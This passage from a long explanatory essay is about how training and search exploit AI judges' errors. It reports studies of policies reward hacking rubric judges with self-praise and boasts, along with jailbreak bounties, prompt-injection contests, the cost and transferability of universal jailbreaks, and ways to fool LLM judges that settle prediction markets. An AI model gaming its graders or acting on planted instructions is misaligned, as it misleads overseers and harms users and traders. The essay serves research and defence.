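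The advantage formula explains most of this. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate f and accepts a share m of all answers to the question, the pattern's average advantage is (f − m)/s. At the start, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 21% of all answers to hard problems and about 65% to easy ones. Take a pattern with a false positive rate of 61%:

- On hard problems, s is 0.41 and the average advantage is (0.61 − 0.21)/0.41 = 0.98, so training makes the pattern more common.
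- On easy problems, s is 0.48 and the average advantage is (0.61 − 0.65)/0.48 = −0.08, so training makes it slightly rarer.

To spread, a trick has to beat the policy's ordinary answers. Lyu and colleagues tried multiplying a pattern's frequency by this expected advantage instead of by its false positive rate. The new score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time. (The easy and hard problems came in different proportions from two collections, so difficulty wasn't the only difference between them.)

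The same formula explains why the first exploit may not last. If the boast has spread to nearly all of the policy's answers, the judge accepts about 61% of them, so another boast has an average advantage of about zero. The promised proof, accepted 90% of the time, then has a large advantage if the policy still produces it occasionally. In a repeat of the first run in the table, the boast took off at step 50 and the promised proof at step 70, and by step 300 the promised proof had replaced the boast. This didn't happen in the original run because the promised proof had already disappeared from the policy's answers.

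A second pattern took off in six runs, each time with a higher false positive rate than the first. So exposure at the start predicts which exploit comes first, while the false positive rate matters more for which one lasts. An engineer who blocks only the first exploit may gain little time. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule blocking the winning pattern, another pattern took off only 10 steps later than the original winner in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

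### Habits from before training

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns because their policy rarely produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 natural answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03. Extending the timing formula far beyond the data suggests a wait of roughly 11,000 steps before exploitation, but the runs lasted 300. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

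The experiment is therefore good evidence about which available trick a policy ends up using, but not about how often policies have a usable trick to begin with. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. Every run used the same small policy on maths problems, and the detectors covered only known patterns.

Planting isn't always necessary, as the accidental "Thought Process:" collapse showed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give another example in *OPD Before RL*. They prepared policies for training in two ways, both using a larger model that could see the rubric as the teacher. One policy imitated complete answers the larger model had written to maximise the rubric score. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

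Both versions then trained on science questions against the same judge, Qwen3-32B. After 600 steps, a keyword search found that 75.2% of the first version's answers claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the second version's. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, the first version described its own answer as complete, factual and clearly labelled, and the judge gave it full marks. The second version gave actual equations and scored 0.648.

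Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the judge regrade the flagged answers and told it not to give credit for such claims alone. The first version's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Both versions had the same judge, so the difference must come from how they were prepared. The researchers suggest that the first version may have learned to make such claims from the larger model's answers. This fits the idea of exposure, but they didn't test it by reporting how often each version made such claims before reinforcement learning.

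### Discoverability

A policy can also learn a trick during training because the trick happens to accompany good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a set of training environments called CHERRL. One judge graded answers by a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature. By keeping the two scores separate, the researchers could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus.

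They trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, one for each combination of four kinds of feature and two tasks. They counted exploitation as starting once the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. Because the start date depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 combinations of them and took the most common result.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step when exploitation began | Odds ratio |
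|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Warm closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical advice | A stock phrase such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | A fixed three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical advice | Praise of its own answer | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Praise of its own answer | 478 | 0.53 |
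| Following instructions | Warm closing remarks | Never | – |
| Medical advice | A fixed structure | Never | – |

Wang, Hao and colleagues use "discoverability" to mean how easily a policy finds such a bias. They link it to the odds ratio in the last column, which compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful answers. Features with low ratios took longer to exploit, which fits Egashira and colleagues' results on conditional advantage. But the evidence for this relationship comes from six runs, and the feature with the highest ratio was the third to be exploited.

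The two runs without exploitation show how much exploitation depends on the task. The bonus for warm closing remarks was the first to be exploited in medical advice, where such remarks come naturally, but the policy never exploited it in instruction following. Wang, Hao and colleagues think such remarks were too rare there, and that the policy might have found the bonus in a much longer run. The bonus and the model that awarded it were the same in both tasks, so a list of a judge's biases isn't enough to predict which ones a policy will exploit.

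A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier, but by less than one might expect. For the stock phrase in medical advice, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. Once the policy had discovered a feature, how fast it spread seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed structure in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. That structure also spread the most slowly, and a larger bonus didn't make it spread faster.

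A bonus that the model exploited late did more damage than the one it exploited first. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 43.2 after training with the bonus for warm remarks, which it exploited first, and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise, which it took until step 460 to exploit. An engineer who stopped checking after the first few hundred steps would have missed the most damaging exploit.

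Checking isolated points in training can also miss the change, because a polite closing remark doesn't look suspicious in a single answer. A monitor that read samples from 16 evenly spaced steps missed three of the six runs with exploitation. An AI agent that could compare any steps it chose, without seeing the bonus, detected all six and dated the exploitation to within 20 steps on average.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. They give the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. In the runs with the weak judge, that judge's score did not reveal the peak, because it was still rising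 near the end.

### Selection without training

A search can find a judge's errors even if nothing learns from them. Researchers who test a chatbot's safety often make many attempts to get a harmful answer, and a judge decides which attempts succeeded. In the best-of-N attack, software randomly changes the characters of a forbidden request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. If the judge mistakes a random one in 10,000 harmless answers for a harmful one, 10,000 attempts at a request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, even if the chatbot never gives a harmful answer.

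*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such results against human labels, using 100 forbidden requests, four open models and five kinds of attack. In the example it highlights, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared. But when the study multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful), best-of-N had the lowest rate.

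Suppose one attack has a reported success rate of 90% and a precision of 20%, while another has a success rate of 50% and a precision of 60%. Multiplying the two figures gives corrected success rates of 18% and 30%, which reverses the ranking. This correction suits a tester who stops at the first flagged answer. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers per request, which makes it more likely that at least one is really harmful.

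The selection effect seems to come mostly from the number of attempts. One of the other attacks used a judge's scores to improve its prompts, so it could in principle have adapted to that judge's weaknesses. But neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings of harm rose consistently during the attacks whose progress the study tracked. The researchers suspect that the attacks mainly stop the chatbot from refusing, without making what it then writes more harmful.

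The human labels cover only answers that the StrongREJECT judge flagged as harmful. Labelling the rest would have cost too much, since most attempts end in a plain refusal. We therefore can't tell from the labels how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. Other judges also look worse on this set than they would on all attempts, because the easy refusals are gone and every harmless answer that remains is one StrongREJECT wrongly flagged.

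The reported totals also contain an error. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, which is 22% and 78%, but gives the shares as 78% and 22%. The counts are probably correct, because the paper also reports fewer answers at higher harm ratings. If so, StrongREJECT's overall precision was only about 22%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a different classifier on 596 answers from a standard validation set and found that its precision was 83.5% and that it caught 97.4% of the harmful answers. The gap in precision is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the judges differ.

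The errors weren't random either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other judges on a balanced sample of 2,746 labelled answers, and on average they did only slightly better than guessing. Three of them were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, there would have been no such drop. Part of it may come from a shared tendency to flag anything that sounds harmful, which would make judges fail together on harmless answers that StrongREJECT had already wrongly rated harmful. On several of the forbidden requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

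## What do jailbreak bounties and sales show about paid search?

Some AI developers pay bounties to outsiders who find errors in their safeguards. When a jailbreak gets a chatbot to answer a dangerous question, the safeguards have allowed something they should have refused, which is a false positive. The largest bounties are for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, much as the torn-box photo works for any refund claim. A one-off jailbreak may not help with the next question.

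### Who pays for jailbreaks

In 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The bounty tested a prototype of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on the test over two months. To succeed, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one that did.

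Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams passed every level. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two needed several individual jailbreaks. The four teams shared $55,000. Anthropic announced its next program, again for universal jailbreaks, later that year in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

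OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten questions about biological and chemical weapons, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that worked on five questions. That July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the program permanent and private. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the announcement gives no results.

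The security company Gray Swan runs prize contests in which people attack many models and each success counts separately. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the largest so far, in October 2026, offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants used indirect prompt injection, which means they hid instructions in content such as web pages and tried to get an AI agent to obey them. The agent has to decide which text to treat as an instruction, so obeying planted text is a false positive, even though an agent isn't strictly a judge model.

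Criminals who resell access to jailbroken models don't publish their finances, so the useful figures come from legal buyers. Even a known resale price would be a poor measure of how hard the jailbreak was to find, because a seller can charge many customers for the same one. A seller who spent $300 finding a jailbreak could recover that by charging 100 customers $3 each.

### What one success costs

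The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a contest with Gray Swan in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks against 22 models, and Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a later contest that the institute sponsored with several developers. The last column of the table shows the prize money divided by the number of successful attacks.

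| Program | Participants | Effort | Successes | Prize money | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype test | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | – | – |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | 4 winning teams | $55,000 | $13,750 |
| UK institute and Gray Swan | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | 62,000 | $171,800 | $2.77 |
| Prompt-injection contest | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | $40,000 | $4.63 |

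A success in Anthropic's public challenge cost nearly 5,000 times as much as one in the UK institute's Gray Swan contest, largely because the two defined success differently. Anthropic's winners had to pass eight levels against a single well-guarded model, while a Gray Swan contestant had to get only one of many agents to do one forbidden thing once.

The averages also combine models with very different results. In the prompt-injection contest, 0.5% of attempts worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prize money averaged just under 15 cents per attempt, or about $29 per success for Opus and $1.73 for Gemini. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a similar spread in a November 2026 contest, from 0.3% of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

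A criminal couldn't necessarily buy successes at these prices. If the organizers set the prize pool in advance, twice as many successes would halve the cost of each. The contestants also work for very little. If an attempt takes two minutes, 15 cents per attempt is $4.50 an hour, so many probably take part for practice, reputation or fun. Kahn reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. An attacker who had to hire the contestants would pay far more.

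### What a bounty price reveals

A claimed bounty shows that at least one capable team was willing to search for a chance at that sum. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because the jailbreak may be too hard to find or the reward too small to attract the right people. Anthropic's top reward of $15,000 was about $5 per hour people spent on the prototype, so the lack of a winner is only weak evidence about what an attacker with more money could find.

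A higher reward doesn't prove that the task has become harder. OpenAI may have doubled its bounty because universal jailbreaks were harder to find, because it thought they would do more harm, or because too few good people had applied. The April 2026 terms also required less than the 2025 terms for the same reward, because a jailbreak had to get through five questions instead of ten. If a jailbreak has a 75% chance of working on each question, independently, it has a 24% chance of getting through all five and a 6% chance of getting through all ten.

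Comparing bounties also doesn't show how much harder one kind of flaw is to find than another. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the company's maximum payout for an exceptional software flaw, which is more than three times what it pays for a universal jailbreak. The difference could reflect the damage a software flaw can do or what others would pay for it.

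FAR.AI measured the difficulty of the search more directly in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced tester then put together another 500 by judgment, without tailoring them to any model. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 dangerous requests in one of five subject areas, such as biology or hacking.

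| Model | Universal out of 1,000 random candidates | Universal out of 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) stresses that they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and aren't market prices.

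On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random candidates were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. This gap is strong evidence against random errors, because if the errors were random, the tester's choice of building blocks wouldn't matter. The expert's candidates did best in the same areas as the random ones (rank correlation 0.93), so experience seems to have made the known weaknesses much easier to exploit without uncovering new kinds.

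An automated judge graded these answers, but its mistakes probably didn't inflate the counts much. In a sample of 600 answers that people also labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. Scattered false alarms at that rate couldn't make a useless candidate pass 54 of 72 requests.

The zeros in the table don't rule out universal jailbreaks. After no successes in 1,000 random candidates, we can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These attacks cost more but can work better on the strongest models.

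Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, a month before FAR.AI tested the model. The two results are compatible if that jailbreak wasn't universal, used a method outside the test, or no longer worked in July. Newer models still fail sometimes. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon.

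### Does the same jailbreak work again?

Retrying a successful attack is a better test of whether the errors are random than counting successes. The total can't show whether they are, even though successes in the prompt-injection contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, as we would expect if each attempt had the same small chance of succeeding.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and task. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had beaten a model beat it again. An ordinary attempt against Opus 4.5 worked only 0.5% of the time, so a winning attack was at least 100 times as likely to work as a new one. (Only 44 of the attacks had originally beaten Opus, so its figure is rough.)

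Many attacks also failed when repeated, so luck played a part. A buyer can still use an unreliable attack if a failure doesn't get the attacker's account closed, since an attack that works half the time needs two tries on average.

The contest's judges could also repeat their errors. However, 39 of the 41 tasks included a programmed check that the agent had taken the forbidden action, and most of these also used an LLM judge to decide whether the agent's reply concealed the action. The other two tasks relied on the LLM judge alone.

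Gray Swan's figures for another group of 26 models support the same conclusion. Only 1,179 of 4,508 participants had any success, although 2.8% of all attempts worked. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Many of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few tries, which would partly explain why so few participants succeeded. Skill or knowledge of earlier successes probably explains some of the rest.

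### Does it work on other requests?

One of the four winning teams in Anthropic's public challenge passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If each request had an independent 4.4% chance of succeeding, a jailbreak would pass eight levels in a row about once in 70 billion tries, but the participants had only about 300,000 chats.

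The 4.4% comes from a different set of attacks, and human contestants may do better. But even if all 300,000 chats had gone into runs of eight, and errors were independent, each chat would need about a 27% chance of success to produce one full pass on average. A shared weakness is a much more natural explanation.

In the prompt-injection contest, one template worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models, with only small changes to the wording. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with similar text and found this template and four others, which each worked on three to eight tasks. These five groups contain 117 attacks, less than 5% of the successes they compared. The true share of successes that used a widely reusable template is probably higher, because two attacks can use the same idea in different words.

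The method also groups only successes, so it doesn't show how often contestants tried each template and failed. FAR.AI's test avoids this problem because it tried every candidate that reached the final stage on all 72 requests in the subject area. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely than the random ones to work in three or more areas.

### Does it work on other models?

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the hardest target in the contest, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attackers may therefore learn little about a hard model by practicing on an easy one, but a jailbreak for a hard model can be useful against almost any other model.

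These rates may overstate how often attacks transfer unchanged, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another before submitting it. But CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes earlier jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on leading systems.

A fixed collection of jailbreaks often does much less. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measured how often a range of models gave unsafe answers with and without the same set of attacks. The attacks raised the average rate from 11.08% to 18.65%. But they lowered the rate on three models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6), perhaps because a strange prompt can make a dangerous request more conspicuous. Someone who buys a list of jailbreaks could easily get worse results than by asking plainly.

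### How long does a jailbreak last?

A jailbreak's value depends on how long it keeps working. One that costs $278 to find and earns its owner $10 a day has to work for 28 days to break even. Researchers don't seem to have published data on how long jailbreaks last. Private bounty programs make this data harder to collect, because participants who have signed a nondisclosure agreement may not be free to say when a jailbreak stopped working.

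Indirect evidence suggests that the exact wording of a jailbreak stops working sooner than the method behind it. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked widely circulated prompts. The underlying methods still worked on Grok and Gemini. Some of the components that worked came from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI estimates that a person could find such material in about 15 minutes.

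A new version of a model can remove some weaknesses and leave others. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had as many or more in the other four subject areas. Google's models improved more clearly in the prompt-injection tests. The 2,679 rerun attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't part of the original contest. An attacker would still have hundreds of working attacks to reuse against Gemini 3 Pro.

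Search has also slowed on some models. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, contestants jailbroke some open Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Fredrikson says models have become much more robust since then, and fewer people are both able and willing to do this work.

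Researchers have much better data on how long software flaws survive. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 117 days between the disclosure of a flaw in Apache software libraries and the first release without it. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes to Linux, which Android is built on, took to reach users. The median was 21.5 days for Google's monthly versions of the Android kernel and 181 days for Pixel phones, although the Pixel figure comes from only eight cases.

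A company that hosts its own model can avoid the last of these delays by updating a filter for every user at once. But while a software patch usually removes the faulty code, a filter update may block one version of a jailbreak and miss a reworded one, so the underlying weakness can persist even after a fast update.

### Why do most software flaws go unused?

Not every error someone finds is worth using. Security researchers record tens of thousands of software flaws each year, but only a small share ever appear in known attacks.

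However, if attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws, the number they exploit still grows with the total. Suppose that share is 1%. If cheaper search doubles the total from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws rises from 500 to 1,000, even though the typical flaw is no more useful.

Attackers probably leave flaws unused because they already have one dependable way in, or because the software isn't worth attacking. Unreliable exploits don't seem to be the main reason. Of 17 working exploits for kernel flaws in *Aftershock*, 12 succeeded in at least nine out of ten trials, which is better than the rerun attacks on AI agents. The same probably applies to jailbreaks. The 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 aren't worth 385 times as much as one, unless the company blocks them one at a time.

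Still, a larger share of jailbreaks than of software flaws may be worth using, because a universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards of a model that millions of people can reach, while a flaw in an obscure program may give an attacker nothing. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate jailbreaks by severity, as security teams already do for software flaws. The ratings would take into account how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

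## What happens when a model's verdict decides who gets money?

In a prediction market, the verdict itself is worth money, whereas a jailbreak is valuable for what someone can do with it afterwards. People in these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 24 cents roughly means that traders put the chance at 24%. Someone then has to settle the contract by deciding whether the event happened.

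Markets also change which errors people can exploit. When a model judging refund claims rejects an honest one, no cheat benefits. In a market, a wrong "yes" or "no" pays everyone who bet on that answer, so someone gains from every error.

### Settling markets with a model

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how Polymarket, a leading prediction market, settles its contracts. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal in time, it stands. Otherwise, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. Disputed markets have had $972 million in trading volume. One of the largest asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket to a NATO summit, the token holders voted "no", and angry traders complained that a few large holders had too much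 power.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes using an LLM judge instead in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. (The publisher belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the field.) The scheme has four steps:

1. The creator of a contract chooses an exact model version, an exact prompt and the sources that the model may consult.
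2. The creator records these choices on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly edit.
3. Traders read them before betting, and stay away if they don't like them.
4. When the contract ends, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

Hall argues that nobody can bribe a model judge, because it owns no tokens and has no stake in the outcome. He adds that everyone can see the rules before betting and nobody can change them afterwards. He accepts that models misread articles and invent facts. But he thinks the judge doesn't have to be perfect as long as it is predictable, because traders who know which model will judge can adjust their prices for its tendencies.

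Traders can adjust the price for a judge's errors if everyone knows about them. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the judge never misses a real event but says "yes" to 5% of events that didn't happen. A contract that pays $1 on a "yes" is then worth 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = $0.24, and a trader who buys at that price breaks even on average. But a trader who knows how to make the judge say "yes" can buy 100,000 contracts for $24,000 and collect $100,000. (Large purchases push up the price, so the real profit would be smaller.) Other traders would have to guess whether someone will cheat and in which direction, so the price would partly reflect those guesses instead of the chance of the event.

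### Practicing on a copy

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had already described a more basic problem in a January 2024 essay, *Vitalik Buterin: Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications*. If the judge is a closed model, outsiders can't check how it works and have to trust whoever runs it. If it is open, an attacker can download it, find an input that fools it, and use that input on the real system.

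An attacker who can practice on a copy of the judge can profit even from random errors, as long as the same draft always gets the same verdict. Suppose a trader can plant one article where the judge will read it, and each possible draft has an independent 1% chance of producing the wrong verdict. The market settles only once, so a trader without a copy has a 1% chance of success. A trader with a copy can test 500 drafts first, and has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that a settlement bot built for UMA costs about half a cent per question. At that price, 500 tests cost about $2.50.

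The trader can't fully predict the verdict, because the judge will also read articles that don't exist yet. If the judge's errors vary from run to run, a draft that worked in tests could also fail in the final run. The trader can reduce both risks by looking for a draft that works across many runs and many sets of surrounding articles, or by waiting until just before settlement.

Using a closed model doesn't stop attackers from practicing either. Hall's scheme publishes the prompt and the model version, so anyone who can buy access to the model can run the same tests. Buterin notes that a hidden model isn't secure if people can query it without limit, and that attacks built on one model often work on another. He warns that a prediction market with an attackable AI judge could lose a lot of money all at once.

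Closed models are also hard to audit. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* points out that vendors can update them silently, so nobody can be sure of reproducing a verdict. (Gensyn offers a reproducible judge of its own.) Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues that AI judges can fix these markets only if their decisions are reproducible. But any gain in reproducibility that helps traders check a payout also helps a cheat predict the verdict by running the judge beforehand.

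Hall doesn't discuss attackers practicing on a copy of the model, but he does argue that a fixed model would be hard to fool. Someone would have to plant stories in its sources or corrupt its training data long in advance, and he expects both to be harder than bribing a voter. He recommends using many overlapping sources. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a forum post, similarly argues that if a model gives each source a certain weight, tampering with one source can't shift the result by more than that weight. This is a good argument that a single false report can do only limited damage, but it assumes that the report's text can't change its own weight. A planted page that imitates an official announcement, or that contains instructions to the model, might get far more weight than it deserves.

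Buterin returned to the subject in September 2025, after the security researcher Eito Miyamura showed that a calendar invitation containing a jailbreak could make ChatGPT send someone's private emails to an attacker. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports that he predicted people would put "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they could if an AI allocated funding. He prefers competing models that a human jury can check.

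*Why ‘info finance’ is the future, not ‘AI governance,’ per Vitalik Buterin* quotes him as adding that jailbreaking "is not a binary". He compared the milder forms to a fraudster who wears a suit to look trustworthy. These may be harder to stop in a market, because a filter can search an article for commands addressed to the judge, but a well-written false news story doesn't contain any.

### Accuracy on past markets

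Researchers have tested AI judges on markets that people had already settled. Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, describes its test in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*. Kota used questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Wen and colleagues looked only at disputed markets.

| Test | Questions | Standard of correctness | Best overall result |
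|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink | 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, each with over $100,000 traded | Polymarket's settlement | 89.3% |
| Kota | 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed in or after May 2025 | Kalshi's settlement | 83.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | UMA's final resolution | 89.6% |

Chainlink's judge, which used GPT-4o, got 99.7% of sports questions right but only 85.0% of those on cryptocurrency and 84.3% of those on politics. Kota suspects that even these figures are too high, because Chainlink didn't check whether the model had seen the answers in training, and because heavily traded markets get unusually thorough press coverage.

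Kota tried to avoid the first problem by using recent questions. Three models read the same set of up to ten articles and then voted, with more weight for more confident answers. Kota lists GPT-5 Nano as one of the three in the text, but GPT-4o in the tables. The models got 92.9% right on sports, 66.1% on cryptocurrency and 58.0% on companies. Answering "no" to every question in the whole set would have been right 59% of the time. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those.

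Wen and colleagues' test has the hardest cases, but it measures agreement with UMA's decision, which may itself be wrong. A model that called Zelensky's jacket "not a suit" would score a point whether or not the angry traders were right. The researchers also told the models to search only for information from before the decision, but a model that ignored this instruction could have found that decision.

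The best models were very consistent in this test. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three runs on 95.75% of markets.

### When someone plants the evidence

The articles in these tests were mostly written for ordinary readers. Reporters covering a football match in 2025 had no reason to fool an AI judge, since none was going to settle these bets. In the refund formula, the share of inputs with a trigger (q) was therefore probably close to zero, so the tests provide little evidence of how often a trigger would work (a).

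An accuracy figure also counts every market equally, but cheats will prefer the large ones. Suppose ten of a platform's 1,000 markets hold half of its money, in equal shares. If cheats reverse the verdict in five of those ten, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but those five markets hold a quarter of the money.

Some of the errors Kota describes suggest what a cheat might try. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten articles mentioned it, and all three models answered "no". Another was whether the S&P 500 stock index would pass a certain level before 2026. It did, but the search had found only old forecasts, and all three again answered "no". On a question about cuts to Medicaid, the American health program for people with low incomes, the figures in the articles pointed to "yes",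 but the models answered "no" because no article confirmed that the bill had become law.

In all three cases, the models treated a lack of confirmation as evidence that the event hadn't happened. This looks like a systematic error, and a trader may be able to trigger it. Someone who had bet on "no" could try to push the confirming articles out of the search results, while someone who had bet on "yes" could try to supply a false confirmation. Kota didn't test planted articles, so we don't know how often either trick would work.

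People may already have tampered with evidence in markets without an AI judge. Hall describes a contract on who controlled a piece of territory in Ukraine. The contract was to settle according to a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. Even a judge model that read the edited map perfectly would have given the wrong verdict.

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a design in which the traders themselves supply the evidence. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is better at some task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Once traders have submitted a set number of questions, the market works out the share θ that each model answers correctly. It then draws the winner at random, with better chances for models with higher scores. With two models, the first wins with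 probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ)),

where a smaller τ gives the leader a bigger advantage. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, τ is 0.1, and the models score 60% and 50%. The first model then has a 73% chance of winning. If a trader replaces ten questions on which the models do equally well with ten that only the first model gets right, its chance rises to 75%. With 100 such replacements, it rises to 88%.

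This formula limits how much a few questions can affect the outcome, and Hossain and colleagues use this limit to prove that traders can gain very little by withholding evidence. But the proof assumes that traders can't fabricate evidence. An LLM judge has to catch fabrications, and people can put down a deposit to dispute its decisions. The design therefore moves the problem from the final verdict to the evidence check, where a cheat who fools the judge many times can still change the result.

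None of this work documents a trader who made money by fooling an AI judge. The three accuracy tests replayed old markets, so nobody could profit from the models' errors.

### The Freysa game

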